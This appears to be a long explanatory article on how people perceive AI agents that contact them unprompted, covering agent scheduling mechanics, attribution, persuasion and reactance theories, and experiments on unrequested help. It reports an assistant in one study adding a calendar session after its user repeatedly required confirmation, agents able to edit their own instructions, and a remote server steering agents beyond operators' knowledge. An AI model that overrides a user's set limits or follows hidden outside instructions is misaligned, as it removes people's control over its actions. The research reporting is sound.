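# How people perceive an AI that contacts them first

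## What it means for an AI to make the first contact

For most of their short history, AI assistants built on language models responded only when a person typed something. Many now also send notifications, chat messages and emails without being asked, and some place phone calls. A first contact is a message, email or call that an AI initiates without a request from the recipient. The term covers an email from an AI the recipient has never heard of, as well as a note from their own assistant, even if they have exchanged messages before.

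Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use machines, usually call a system proactive if it acts or speaks before anyone asks it to. Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, complain that researchers apply the term both to simple reminders and to systems that anticipate a person's goals and act on them, although the two work quite differently. An alarm that rings at seven because its owner set it for that time does not initiate contact in any interesting sense. In harder cases, the software's own output determines whether it sends a message, what the message says and who receives it.

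Software of that kind reached ordinary subscribers in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI launched always-on personal agents called Dots, which *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent that never clocks out* (Keverenge, 2026) presented as a reply to a rival product from Meta. Dots run scheduled checks between conversations, according to *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026). On December 2, OpenAI opened them to its Plus subscribers and announced that each Dot would get its own email address (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*).

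### How an agent comes to write

A language model on its own turns text into text. It has no clock, and it does nothing between one input and the next. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in a program that feeds it text, stores files for it and carries out the commands it produces, such as a web search or an email. These commands are the agent's tools. The person or company that set the agent running and can stop it is the operator. OpenClaw, an open-source program that people run on their own machines, has public documentation detailed enough to follow one unrequested message from beginning to end. (Words like "reads" and "decides" are shorthand here for what the software does. They imply nothing about an inner life.)

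An agent needs something to wake it, usually a timer. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes a default job, the "Proactive check", which runs every 30 minutes. Operators can add jobs for set times, such as a briefing at seven each morning. The program also runs the model again to follow up when a background process finishes or a task gets stuck. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* documents a second agent program, in which the wake-up reaches the model as a plain message in the user's role. The model in these systems always has a prompt, so a message that the recipient did not ask for began as a reply to a timer or an event.

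Next, the model reads its input. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents in a live test environment while twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break them. On every turn, the program gave the model files containing the agent's persona, its operating instructions, notes on its tools and a profile of its user. Other files held long-term memory, daily logs and a checklist of what to look at on each scheduled check. The agents could edit all of these files, including their own operating instructions. An agent may therefore send an email because of something it wrote in these files a month earlier.

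The agent then chooses whether to write at all. An earlier documentation page, OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, describes the check as a way for the model to "surface anything that needs attention". If nothing does, the model returns a short code, the program discards it, and nobody is contacted. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) also counts doing nothing among the moves open to such an agent. An agent on the default schedule makes 48 checks a day. If one of them leads to an email, the recipient sees one well-aimed message and none of the 47 checks that led to no message. A recipient who goes by that email alone could easily overestimate the agent's judgment.

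Finally, a tool sends the message. OpenClaw's default check sends it to a private chat with the agent's owner. To contact a stranger, an agent typically also needs an email account and permission to use it. Shapira and colleagues had their agents set up accounts with the provider ProtonMail, with a good deal of human help. The agents then answered routine mail themselves and passed unusual cases to their owners.

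In early 2026, agents with timers and scheduled jobs showed surprisingly little initiative. Shapira and colleagues expected agents to use the timers to push long tasks forward, for example by adding steps to their own checklists. The agents very rarely did this and instead asked their operators for detailed instructions, in one case even after the operator had told the agent to act autonomously. Scheduled jobs often failed to run, which may explain part of the result, but even after repairing the setup, the team did not see agents use the timers this way without explicit instructions. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, and models have improved a great deal since, so the finding may no longer hold.

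A second piece of evidence will stay relevant longer because it concerns the agents' instructions. Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and comment in what looks like a sociable way. *Form Without Function* (2026) traces this activity to a file that each agent fetches from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes. The agent follows the file's steps in order, which are to check the feed, perhaps comment, perhaps post, and move on. The site's instructions include the advice to "be the friend who shows up".

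### Whose aim, what timing, which recipient

A hypothetical example helps show how first contacts can vary. A research group assigns an agent to check a public dataset that the group uses in its analysis. The dataset's maintainer, who has never heard of the group or its agent, posts an update. Twenty minutes later, the agent emails the maintainer to say that one column now mixes two units of measurement and to ask for a correction.

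People might say that this AI "reached out on its own". The phrase runs together three questions that have separate answers.

One question is whose aim the contact serves. Here it serves the operator's, because the group wants data it can use. The maintainer may well be glad of the correction, but the group did not set up the agent for the maintainer's sake. The agent's own agenda is any aim the contact serves that is not the recipient's, whether the operator set it or the model chose it within open instructions. The term does not imply bad faith. If the operator had told the agent only to do something useful for science, and the model had picked this dataset and this error, the email could be identical word for word, but no person would have asked for this correction. Developers are making room for that kind of latitude. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*,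 published in October 2026, asks models to use good judgment where their instructions give no explicit guidance, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

It can be hard to tell where an AI's aim came from. On Moltbook, operators installed the software that connects their agents to the site, but the text that prompted the agents to post came from the site's server. Whoever controls the server can presumably rewrite that text between an agent's checks, so operators may not know what their agents are currently trying to do.

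A schedule, the recipient's state or the agent's own task can determine when an agent makes contact. An assistant responds to the recipient's state, for example, when it holds its message until the user has finished a meeting. A contact has task-tied timing when something in the agent's own task gives it a reason to write at that moment. The dataset email has task-tied timing because the agent wrote in response to the updated file failing the group's check. Oh and colleagues draw a related distinction between three things that can start a proactive agent looking for work: a user's request, an outside event or the agent's own periodic review. They treat when to present the result as a further decision, since work done overnight can wait for the morning.

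The agent might instead collect errors all week and email maintainers every Monday at nine, and this maintainer might happen to have posted the update at 8:40. The email again arrives twenty minutes after the update, so the maintainer can't tell the two cases apart from the inbox unless the agent explains the timing in the email.

An agent that wakes only every half hour can write only when its timer fires, so even a message prompted by a task partly follows a schedule. The sensible way to tell whether the task prompted a message is to ask why it went out on this check and not an earlier or later one. In the original example, the task explains the timing. The maintainer, however, may take the twenty minutes as a sign that a machine was watching and reacted quickly, when the agent was only waiting for its next check.

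The last question is whether the recipient is a user or a stranger. A user has agreed to have the agent around, has usually given it some access, and can often change its settings or ask what it is doing. A stranger has no such agreement or control and may not know who the operator is. Shapira and colleagues draw a similar line between an agent's owner and everyone else who deals with it, and add that a displayed identity is not the same as verified authority. If the maintainer in the example worked in the same research group and used the agent every day for other jobs, the aim would still be the group's and the task would still determine the timing, but the email would come from a familiar piece of office software.

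| Version of the dataset email | Whose aim | What set the timing | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The operator's | The agent's own task | Stranger |
| Open instructions | One the model chose | The agent's own task | Stranger |
| Monday mailing | The operator's | A schedule | Stranger |
| Colleague | The operator's | The agent's own task | User |

Comparing a morning reminder from one's own assistant with an unexpected email from an unknown agent would vary all three at once. If people preferred the reminder, researchers could not tell which difference was responsible.

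### Trust, suspicion and perceived agency

Trust means willingness to rely on the sender. Research on automation often borrows Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of ...", quoted in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*. By that standard, a maintainer who praises the agent's email but rechecks every figure in it does not trust it much. Researchers measure trust through people's ratings or behavior, and the two measures can give different results.

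In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 US adults 40 questions each about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw a second answer, which was presented as ChatGPT's but came from an earlier participant, and could switch to it. They also rated how conscious they thought ChatGPT was. Participants who rated it as more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they did not follow the advice more often (a correlation of −0.10).

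Zargham and colleagues point out another weakness of the common rating scales, which come from research on software that waits for its user. The scales do little to measure whether a person feels in control of an unsolicited action or consented to it.

Suspicion is the belief that the sender may be hiding its motive or identity. *The construct of suspicion*, by Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield, reviews work from psychology, marketing, management and other fields. It defines the state of suspicion as the simultaneous occurrence of uncertainty, extra thinking (such as a search for other explanations of something that does not fit) and a perception of possible ill intent. Suspicion is therefore more than low trust: a maintainer who distrusts the agent because it looks like a badly built bot deletes the email, while a suspicious maintainer looks up the sender's domain and wonders who wants that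 column changed, and why. According to the paper, trust inhibits suspicion and distrust can trigger it.

Perceived agency is how far people see the machine as forming intentions and acting on them, whether or not it does. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* reports that more and more users talk about AI assistants in terms once reserved for people and animals, and treats whether they are right as a separate, unsettled question. Psychologists usually divide the minds that people attribute to others into a capacity to reason and plan and a capacity to feel. Participants in the study by Colombatto and colleagues rated ChatGPT at an average of 59 out of 100 for reasoning and planning and 12 for feeling. Those who saw more intelligence in it took its advice more often, and those who saw more feeling in it took its advice somewhat less often.

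Despite that evidence, an agent that seems more purposeful will not necessarily win more trust. Being able to plan is different from having a plan, and ChatGPT had no apparent stake in the population of Colombia. When an agent contacts someone with an agenda of its own, a recipient who sees purpose in it has to ask what that purpose is. A strong sense of agency can also contribute to suspicion, because ill intent has to belong to someone, either the agent or its operator. The maintainer could find the twenty-minute email strikingly purposeful and trust it less for that reason, yet might see the Monday mailing as wholly mechanical and apply its corrections without questioning them.

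This follows from the definitions, but the quiz did not test it, because its participants had signed up to receive advice and its results are correlations. Oh and colleagues studied a related question by giving a small sample of 30 people scenarios about assistants that belonged to their users. Trust fell sharply after an assistant had once gone further than its user wanted, even though its work was correct, and good behavior afterwards did not always restore that trust.

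### The kinds of evidence

Few studies have examined a machine that writes to a stranger to further its own agenda, at a time determined by its own task. Most of what we can say about such contact therefore draws on evidence about its parts. Theories of how people judge machines predict the direction of a reaction but seldom its strength. Laboratory experiments can isolate a single cause, as can vignette experiments, in which people read a description of a situation that researchers vary at random and say how they would react. But participants in both know they are in a study and usually have little to lose. Field experiments record what people do when they receive a real call, but often not what they think of the caller.

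Surveys and user reports cover products in daily use, but they come mostly from people who chose to have those products. Long-term studies can show whether a reaction fades or grows stronger over weeks, which a single session cannot. The evidence on unrequested emails from agents to strangers, the closest match to the dataset example, is mostly case reports, which can show that a reaction occurred but not how common it is.

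## Theories of how people judge a machine that approaches them

Psychologists and philosophers developed the theories most relevant to first contact decades before software could email people unprompted. They were writing about advertisements, orders from other people, chess programs and desktop computers, so the predictions here about a dataset maintainer who gets an unexpected message from an AI agent are inferences from their work.

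### Explaining the email

A person who gets an unexpected email will usually want to know what caused it. Harold Kelley's covariation theory (1967) describes how people might find the cause of someone's behavior by checking what the behavior varies with. *The How and What of Why* (McArthur, 1972) illustrates the theory with John, who laughs at a comedian. An observer can ask whether other people laugh at this comedian too (consensus), whether John laughs at few other comedians (distinctiveness), and whether John has laughed at this one before (consistency). If all three answers are yes, the observer should attribute the laughter to the comedian. If hardly anyone else laughs, while John laughs at nearly every comedian and always has, the cause seems to be something about John. If John has almost never laughed at this comedian before, something about the occasion becomes a more likely explanation.

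In the dataset example, the agent corresponds to John and the file to the comedian. Suppose other users have reported the same column, the agent seldom writes to maintainers, and it has written about this file whenever a similar error appeared. The maintainer should then think something is wrong with the file. If nobody else has complained and the agent writes to hundreds of maintainers a week, the maintainer should look for the cause in the agent or its operator.

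The answer also affects what the maintainer expects next. In McArthur's example, a person takes three helpings of dessert. An observer who attributes this to the person's love of food will expect them to eat a lot at other times too, while one who attributes it to the dessert might expect them to ask for the recipe. Similarly, a maintainer who attributes the email to the agent should expect more emails about other files, while one who attributes it to the mixed units should expect the emails to stop once the column is corrected.

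A user whose assistant has been sending messages for months can make these comparisons, but a stranger who has received one email can't. *The processes of causal attribution* (Kelley, 1973) describes a second account alongside covariation, called configuration, for judging a single event. People rely on what they already believe about the causes of such events, and they give less weight to one possible cause when they can see another plausible one, which Kelley called discounting. A real error in the file is a plausible cause of an email about an error, and an update twenty minutes earlier is a plausible cause of its timing. A maintainer who can see both has less need to suppose a hidden motive. This is the main theoretical reason to think that a message arouses less suspicion when its timing is tied to a task.

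Discounting only weakens a suspicion, though. Someone trying to get the maintainer's login could find a real error and use it as a pretext. Kelley also held that people infer a stronger motive when someone acts despite having to make a sacrifice. A human stranger who spends an hour tracking down a units error presumably cares about the data. An agent can send an email with almost no effort, so the maintainer has no such evidence that it is sincere.

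People may not do this reasoning at all. McArthur points out that a questionnaire that gives people the relevant information can't show whether they would look for it themselves. A maintainer with forty unread emails, for example, may never check whether the agent has written to anyone else.

### Spotting an attempt to persuade

The email asks for something, and most adults know a lot about people who want something from them. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, argued that research on persuasion had ignored this knowledge, which includes persuaders' goals and tactics and how to cope with them. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe it as consumers' understanding of common marketing tactics and their assumptions about marketers' goals. According to Nielsen, Bellger and Siems, the idea builds on Wright's earlier work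 on the "schemer schema", a consumer's skeptical picture of how marketers operate.

The central step in the model is a change of meaning, which happens when a recipient recognizes some feature of a message as a tactic and starts to read it differently. Suppose the agent's email opens with praise for the maintainer's careful documentation. The maintainer enjoys the praise at first, but after recognizing it as a standard way to soften up a stranger before a request, they treat it as evidence about the sender. They start thinking less about the column and more about what the sender wants. A friendly tone can be reinterpreted in the same way. A recipient who learned that an agent had instructions to act like a friend, as agents on Moltbook do, would probably respond less warmly to its friendliness.

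Friestad and Wright's model allows for people to notice persuasion without resisting it. The maintainer might conclude that a research group wants clean data, find that reasonable, and fix the column. On this model, a sender's agenda should damage trust mainly when the recipient thinks the sender has concealed it. Disclosure could therefore protect trust or reduce it. If the agent states that a research group needs the correction, the maintainer has less left to uncover. But a maintainer who had taken the email for a disinterested favor would learn that someone has an interest in the correction.

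The model also separates what a recipient knows about persuasion from what they know about the topic and the sender. The maintainer knows the dataset thoroughly but knows nothing about the agent, so a sensible maintainer would judge the email by opening the file. A recipient without that expertise, such as a shop owner emailed about a flaw in the shop's website, would have to rely on general ideas about unexpected emails, and those ideas are mostly about spam and fraud.

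People acquire persuasion knowledge through experience, and few have much experience of AI agents pursuing their own tasks. They will probably rely on what they know about whatever seems most similar. A software developer who gets automated bug reports every day might treat an agent's email as another of those, while an archivist might take the same email for phishing. Reactions should also change as people learn why such agents usually contact them, so evidence from the first year of agent emails may not hold for long.

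### Resisting pressure

A recipient can trust the sender, see no trick, and still not want to do as the email asks. Jack Brehm's theory of reactance (1966) describes this urge to resist when one's freedom to choose seems threatened. According to *Attitude Change From an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom* (Sensenig and Brehm, 1968), people generally feel free to choose their own position on an issue. An attempt to influence them threatens that freedom and arouses reactance, which works against compliance. If reactance is strong enough, they move away from the position the other person wanted them to take.

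Sensenig and Brehm's experiment, which was based on the theory, shows what they counted as a threat. Pairs of students had to write essays defending the same side of an issue, and each student believed that the other would pick the side. Some got a note that began "I've decided we will both agree". Others got a note that stated a preference and added "if it's all right with you". The experimenters always assigned the side that the student already favored, because the theory predicts that people resist an order even when they welcome its content. In the dataset example, the maintainer might resent "Please correct this by Friday" even if they already planned to fix the column that afternoon.

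The theory also predicts more reactance when a threat to one freedom implies threats to others. Sensenig and Brehm varied this by leading some students to expect a note on one essay and others to expect notes on all five. Similarly, if an agent's first email says that the agent will check every release from now on, the maintainer may expect many more opinions about file formats, column names and release dates. A maintainer who attributes the email to the agent, rather than to a single faulty column, expects more emails and so has more to resist.

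Reactance is easy to confuse with suspicion because both can end in an ignored email. Sensenig and Brehm themselves insisted on a related distinction: for reactance to explain resistance, the resistance must not come mainly from a bad impression of the other person. A maintainer could rate the agent as competent and honest and put off the correction anyway. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* likewise treats threats to freedom and concern about deception as separate motives, and adds reluctance to change. A researcher who counted only corrected columns could not tell which of these had stopped a maintainer. (An unrequested correction may also call the maintainer's competence into question, a reaction called self-threat that experiments on unrequested help have examined.)

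One email probably provokes little reactance. Sensenig and Brehm note that good information, an apparently expert source or an unimportant issue can all outweigh reactance, which more often weakens an influence attempt than reverses it. A stranger's email is also easy to delete. An assistant with access to its user's calendar may be a greater threat to freedom, even though the user chose it, because it can change the calendar as well as make requests.

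### Social habits and apparent minds

Unlike the theories above, which apply to any sender, some theories deal specifically with machines. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed experiments in which people applied social rules and expectations to computers, including gender stereotypes, politeness and reciprocity. They called this behavior mindless, a term from the psychologist Ellen Langer, because a few social cues trigger a habit and people respond without considering that the other party is a machine, even though they know it is.

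An email contains many such cues, from the greeting to the thanks at the end. If the habits carry over, the maintainer should answer a polite agent politely, and might feel they should correct the error in return for a useful report. People also expect strangers to explain who they are and why they are writing, so an agent that starts with its request may seem rude, as a person would. However, a very odd email could make the maintainer think about what sent it, and the habits might then not operate.

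Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, asked whether people who behave socially toward a computer are responding to the machine itself or to an unseen programmer or other person behind it. The question matters more now that a machine can write first. A maintainer who gets an email from an AI agent will wonder what it wants if they are responding to the machine, but who set it running if they are responding to a person behind it. In the second case, they could be deeply suspicious of the email without attributing any agency to the machine.

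Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. The first is to calculate from its physics. The second is to rely on its design, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time without knowing how it works inside. The third, the intentional stance, is to treat the thing as a rational agent by working out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, then predicting that it will do whatever serves those wants. Chess players do this with a program because they can't follow its computations but can predict its moves by assuming, for example, that it wants to protect its queen. Dennett also held that anything this strategy predicts reliably and in detail really does have beliefs and desires, but the claim about perceived agency requires only that people use the strategy.

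The twenty-minute email gives the maintainer reason to attribute beliefs and desires to the agent. An agent that wants clean data and believes that the column is wrong will presumably write again if nothing changes. The Monday mailing gives the maintainer little reason to do this, because knowing that the system is designed to send its list on Mondays at nine predicts the next email well enough.

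*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) lists features that can lead users to experience a chatbot as having intentions: it adapts to what they write, changes with feedback, refers to past conversations, says "I", and makes suggestions that have effects in the world. A stranger's first email can show few of these, since there has been no conversation yet. The maintainer can judge it by its wording, its request and when it arrived. Timing may therefore matter more in a first contact than in a long chat, which gives the user much more to judge by.

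In *On seeing human* (2007), Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo defined anthropomorphism as the tendency to give nonhuman agents humanlike characteristics, motivations, intentions or emotions. Their theory is that people do this more when knowledge about humans comes readily to mind and seems to fit, when they want to explain and understand what the agent does, and when they want social contact. Waytz's later chapter, *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, connects the wish to understand with what the psychologist Robert White called effectance motivation, the desire to deal effectively with one's environment by controlling, predicting and understanding it. A machine that behaves unpredictably frustrates that desire, and treating it as having intentions gives people some basis for predicting what it will do.

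People want to explain an unexpected email from an unknown agent. The theory therefore predicts that the agent will seem more purposeful than if it had used the same words to answer a question, and that this impression will fade as its emails become routine. The wish for social contact matters less when the email is about units of measurement, but it could matter a great deal to a lonely person whose companion app says good morning.

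### Where the theories conflict

Nass and Moon concluded that anthropomorphism could not explain the social behavior they reviewed, whereas Epley and colleagues put it at the center of their theory. They disagree partly because they define the word differently. Nass and Moon meant a sincere belief that the computer is humanlike, and the later definition is looser. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, make the rest of the disagreement testable for AI companions. Drawing attention to a machine's mind, or to its lack of one, should change people's reactions if they need to perceive a mind first, but not if social scripts drive those reactions. Researchers could run a similar test with emails by telling half the maintainers that the agent plans its own work and the other half that it follows a fixed script, then comparing the replies. They would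 need to check that the first group did not simply think the agent was more competent.

The theory of social habit predicts that people respond better to a polite email, but persuasion knowledge theory suggests that a maintainer who stops to think may recognize the politeness as a tactic and like the email less. Both can be right about different recipients, or about the same recipient at different times of day.

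A less familiar disagreement concerns how people react when an agent explains why it made contact when it did. Suppose the agent writes, "I check this file whenever it changes because our analysis depends on it." If people attribute minds in order to cope with surprise, this sentence should make the agent seem less like a mind, because it removes the surprise. But the sentence also supplies the belief and the goal that someone taking the intentional stance needs, so it could make the agent seem more like a mind. A note saying only that an automatic script ran after the update would not separate the two accounts, because both predict that it lowers perceived agency.

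The conflict most relevant to first contact concerns task-tied timing. Discounting predicts that a recent update will lower suspicion because it is a cause outside the agent. Yet the update led to an email only because the agent checked the file, registered the error and wrote instead of staying silent. A maintainer who thinks this through will see the agent as having chosen to act, so perceived agency should rise. The two effects are compatible, because a recipient can believe that an agent has a purpose and that this purpose is exactly the one stated in the email. The net effect on trust depends on the size of each effect, which none of the theories provides.

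Timing a message to the maintainer's work may also make them feel watched. The agent was monitoring a public file, but when it responds to an upload within minutes, the maintainer can't tell whether it also tracks when they log in. A truthful explanation could make this worse, since "I check your file every thirty minutes" explains the timing but also confirms the monitoring. Reactance theory suggests that the maintainer will then resist more, because constant checks imply interference with later decisions. The maintainer could therefore become less suspicious of the agent's motive but more uneasy about being observed, and a questionnaire with a single trust score would not show either change.

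Kelley's covariation theory explains where people locate a cause, but perceived agency depends on whether a cause inside the agent looks like a purpose or a mechanism. An agent that emails a long list of maintainers every Monday shows low distinctiveness and high consistency, so if nobody else is complaining, under the theory people should attribute the email to the agent. That alone does not make the agent seem to intend anything, just as people attribute a drip to a leaking tap without supposing that the tap has a plan. A study that asked only whether "something about the agent" caused the email could not distinguish perceived purpose from perceived mechanism.

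### Predictions that evidence could refute

The discounting prediction is the most open to refutation. It fails if people who receive otherwise identical emails are just as suspicious when they can see the event that prompted the message. Ratings of agency in the same experiment could refute the prediction that a machine seems more purposeful when its timing is tied to a task. Epley and colleagues' account would be weakened if surprising machines seemed no more purposeful than predictable ones. The reactance prediction fails if people go along with demands as readily as with requests that leave them free to refuse. The social habit prediction fails if courtesy makes no difference to how people answer a sender they know to be a machine.

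The theory of persuasion knowledge is harder to refute because Friestad and Wright allow that a person who detects a tactic may resist it, accept it or even admire it. Evidence can only count against the narrower claim that recipients become suspicious once they detect a concealed aim. Dennett's intentional stance is a philosophical account of one way to make predictions. If a maintainer never took this stance toward an agent, that would be evidence against the guess that well-timed emails prompt people to take it, but it would not prove Dennett wrong.

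Reply rates can test only the predictions about trust as behavior. Each row of the table applies when the rest of the email stays the same.

| What differs | Theory | Trust | Suspicion | Perceived agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recipient detects a tactic that conceals an aim | Persuasion knowledge | Lower | Higher | No clear prediction |
| The email makes a demand and implies more to come | Reactance | Less compliance, even if ratings hold up | No change required | No clear prediction |
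| The email is courteous and useful | Social rules | More cooperation | No clear prediction | No change required |
| The timing makes sense in light of a goal | Intentional stance | Depends on the goal | Depends on the goal | Higher |
| The timing is surprising and unexplained | Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Higher, until someone explains it |
| A visible outside event accounts for the timing | Covariation, with discounting | Somewhat higher | Lower | No clear prediction |

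## Experiments on help that nobody asked for

Most controlled experiments on unrequested messages from AI are about offers of help, and they mainly use vignettes that vary whether the person in the story asked for anything. Much of this work rests on the idea of self-threat, which can involve a threat to a person's independence or competence. A colleague who says "let me do that for you" may mean well but can also imply that the other person is not managing.

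The helpers in these experiments work for the recipient, so they lack the agenda that makes the dataset email unusual. The experiments can show how people react when the machine acts first and everything else stays roughly the same.

### An offer of help at work

Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked 761 full-time US workers to imagine preparing a client presentation as part of a consulting team. In one version, a ChatGPT message pops up while they work, saying "Hey, let me help you with this" and asking them to upload their data so that it can work on ideas for the next meeting. In another, the worker types much the same request to ChatGPT, which replies that it would be happy to help. Two further versions replace ChatGPT with a colleague, Taylor, who writes over Microsoft Teams. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, how far they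 agreed with five statements, such as that the helper made them question their competence or challenged their status.

Participants found unrequested help more threatening than requested help, with average ratings of 2.76 and 2.10. Whether the worker had asked for help explained about 6% of the variation in ratings (partial eta squared = 0.061). Most of this effect came from the colleague, Taylor, whose unrequested offer raised average self-threat from 1.83 to 2.83. ChatGPT's pop-up raised it only from 2.37 to 2.70, which explained less than 1% of the variation (0.008). All of these averages are on the "disagree" side of the scale, so the typical participant did not find ChatGPT's message threatening. Most would probably still have accepted its help, since average willingness fell only from 5.43 to 4.91 out of 7.

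The gap was smaller for ChatGPT because asking it for help was already more threatening than asking Taylor (2.37 against 1.83, a partial eta squared of 0.021). When the help came unrequested, the AI and the colleague did not differ significantly. Harari and Amir suggest that asking ChatGPT was more threatening because of reciprocity. A worker who asks a colleague for help can return the favor later, which keeps the two on equal terms, but nobody expects to return a favor to ChatGPT. Harari and Amir did not measure whether participants thought about returning favors, and Nass and Moon's review included experiments in which people did apply that norm to computers. Another possible explanation is concern about status. One of the five statements is about losing status for having used the helper's ideas, and a consultant might worry about what the office thinks of people who rely on ChatGPT, whoever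 started the conversation. Under either explanation, some of the discomfort people report after an AI contacts them may come from dealing with an AI at all.

A second experiment, with 571 workers, tested whether asking permission helps. Harari and Amir preregistered it, recording their plan before collecting the data. The helper was now PPointAI, an imaginary PowerPoint add-on. It did one of three things: answered a request, offered help and asked "Would you like me to proceed?", or announced "I took the liberty of helping you with this" and attached a draft presentation. The researchers thought the question might reduce the threat by leaving the worker some control.

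Asking first made no significant difference. Self-threat averaged 2.93 when PPointAI offered help and 2.84 when it provided help without asking, both higher than the 2.47 for requested help. Differences among the three versions accounted for about 2% of the variation in self-threat. With roughly 190 people per group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from asking, but probably not one large enough to cancel the added threat. Harari and Amir suggest that the question comes too late, because the worker has already taken the message as a comment on their ability. People may also have minded the unrequested help less because the finished draft was useful.

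| Who helped, and how it started | Self-threat (1–7) | Willingness to accept help (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor, requested | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| Taylor, unrequested | 2.83 | 5.46 |
| ChatGPT, requested | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| ChatGPT, unrequested | 2.70 | 4.91 |
| PPointAI, requested | 2.47 | 5.38 |
| PPointAI, offered | 2.93 | 4.88 |
| PPointAI, provided without asking | 2.84 | 5.08 |

Participants were about as willing to accept Taylor's unrequested offer as to accept help that they had themselves requested from ChatGPT.

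### How much self-threat explains

Harari and Amir argue that people turn down unrequested help because it threatens them. They tested this with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate step. Each extra point of self-threat was associated with 0.42 points less willingness to accept help in the first experiment and 0.47 points less in the second. People who felt more threatened also expected the tool to be less useful and were less likely to recommend it. The indirect effect through self-threat was statistically significant for all of these outcomes.

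However, the researchers randomly assigned participants to a story, not to a level of threat. Someone who found the pop-up irritating might have given it a bad score on every question, so the threat may not have caused the unwillingness. Harari and Amir accept that a loss of control or autonomy may operate alongside self-threat.

A rough calculation from the published averages also suggests that self-threat is only part of the explanation. ChatGPT's pop-up raised self-threat by 0.33 points. If each point lowers willingness by 0.42, that increase would lower willingness by about 0.14. Willingness actually fell by 0.52, so self-threat would account for around a quarter of the drop. This is approximate because the 0.42 comes from the stories about ChatGPT and Taylor combined. The same calculation for PPointAI gives about half.

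In *When AI-Based Agents Are Proactive*, Diebel, Goutier and colleagues (2024) gave 92 participants a story about writing code for a new feature, which was taking longer than usual. An AI agent called CoCreator then took over the task, either at the programmer's request or at its own suggestion. Unrequested help lowered satisfaction with the agent from 4.23 to 3.14 out of 7. It also raised participants' loss of competence-based self-esteem from 3.45 to 4.21, measured by agreement with statements such as that the agent made them less confident in their skills. The evidence for this second effect is fairly weak. It was significant after the researchers adjusted for differences such as age, personality and programming experience, but a simple comparison of the two averages would narrowly miss the usual threshold.

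Diebel and colleagues also measured how much participants intended to use the agent. Unrequested help lowered this by 1.64 points, and by 1.41 points after accounting for lost self-esteem, so lost self-esteem explains only about a seventh of the drop. The wording may explain the rest. When CoCreator goes first, it says, "I have noticed that you are taking more time than usual", and adds that the programmer will not be able to review its code. When the programmer goes first, they mention needing more time themselves and choose to give up the review. Participants may have disliked being watched, or losing the right to check code that they were responsible for.

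Harari and Amir's stories avoid those problems, but they also vary whether the worker seems to want help. Workers who ask ChatGPT for help presumably want it, whereas nothing in the pop-up version suggests that the worker is stuck, so some participants may have been reacting to help they did not need. Diebel and colleagues dealt with this by telling everyone that the feature was taking too long. Neither design changes only who starts the interaction, and it may be impossible to isolate that completely, since asking for help involves deciding that one wants it.

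Further experiments looked at when the threat is greatest. *The Threatening Effect of Invoked Help from Highly Competent Intelligent Agents* (Adam, Diebel and Goutier, 2023) reports an experiment with 199 software developers in which help initiated by an agent caused self-threat only if the agent was more competent than the developer. *Proactive and Reactive Help from Intelligent Agents in Identity-Relevant Tasks* (Goutier, Diebel and colleagues, 2024) reports a vignette experiment with 135 people in which unrequested help raised self-threat more when the task mattered to the person's identity. In the CoCreator experiment, participants who knew more about AI lost more self-esteem when the agent went first.

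These results fit the theory well, since help from a weak helper or with a trivial task implies little about anyone's ability. But they are not fully independent, as Diebel and Goutier worked on all three papers. The result on competence may have become more relevant since 2023, because many developers now work with agents that are better than they are at much of the job, and Adam and colleagues found a threat under that condition.

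### Keeping to limits that the user has set

In *The Role of Trust in Proactive Conversational Assistants*, Kraus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) distinguished four levels of initiative: the assistant does nothing unasked, notifies the user, suggests what to do, or intervenes and does it. They built these levels into an assistant for planning tasks to study how each affected trust. They were concerned that the more a system does on its own, the more control the user gives up and the more chances the system has to act against the user's wishes.

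In *Improving Proactive Dialog Agents Using Socially-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Kraus, Wagner and colleagues trained an assistant by rewarding it for the user's trust as well as for finishing the task, and reported more successful cooperation as a result. *A Comparison of Explicit and Implicit Proactive Dialogue Strategies for Conversational Recommendation* (2020) compared recommendations based on what users had told the system with recommendations based on what it had gathered itself. Users' reactions to the two did not differ significantly, although both changed the experience compared with a system that only responded. All of these assistants were much less capable than current agents, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The idea of levels has lasted better, and Oh and colleagues built on it when they tested how people react to an agent that ignores the level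 its user has chosen.

The 30 participants, mostly students and all regular users of language models, read logs of an assistant's work over four simulated weeks. In each log, the user had said how far the assistant could go without approval. One user, for example, was taking a language class and told the assistant always to get confirmation before adding a review session to the calendar. The assistant asked first on Day 2, but on Day 4 it added a session and a reminder without asking, even though the user had repeated the instruction the day before. The slot was free, the reminder was correct and the assistant reported what it had done. The assistant's work stayed correct in all four logs, so only how well it followed the user's preference varied. Participants imagined being the user and rated their trust from 1 to 5 on Days 2, 4 and 7.

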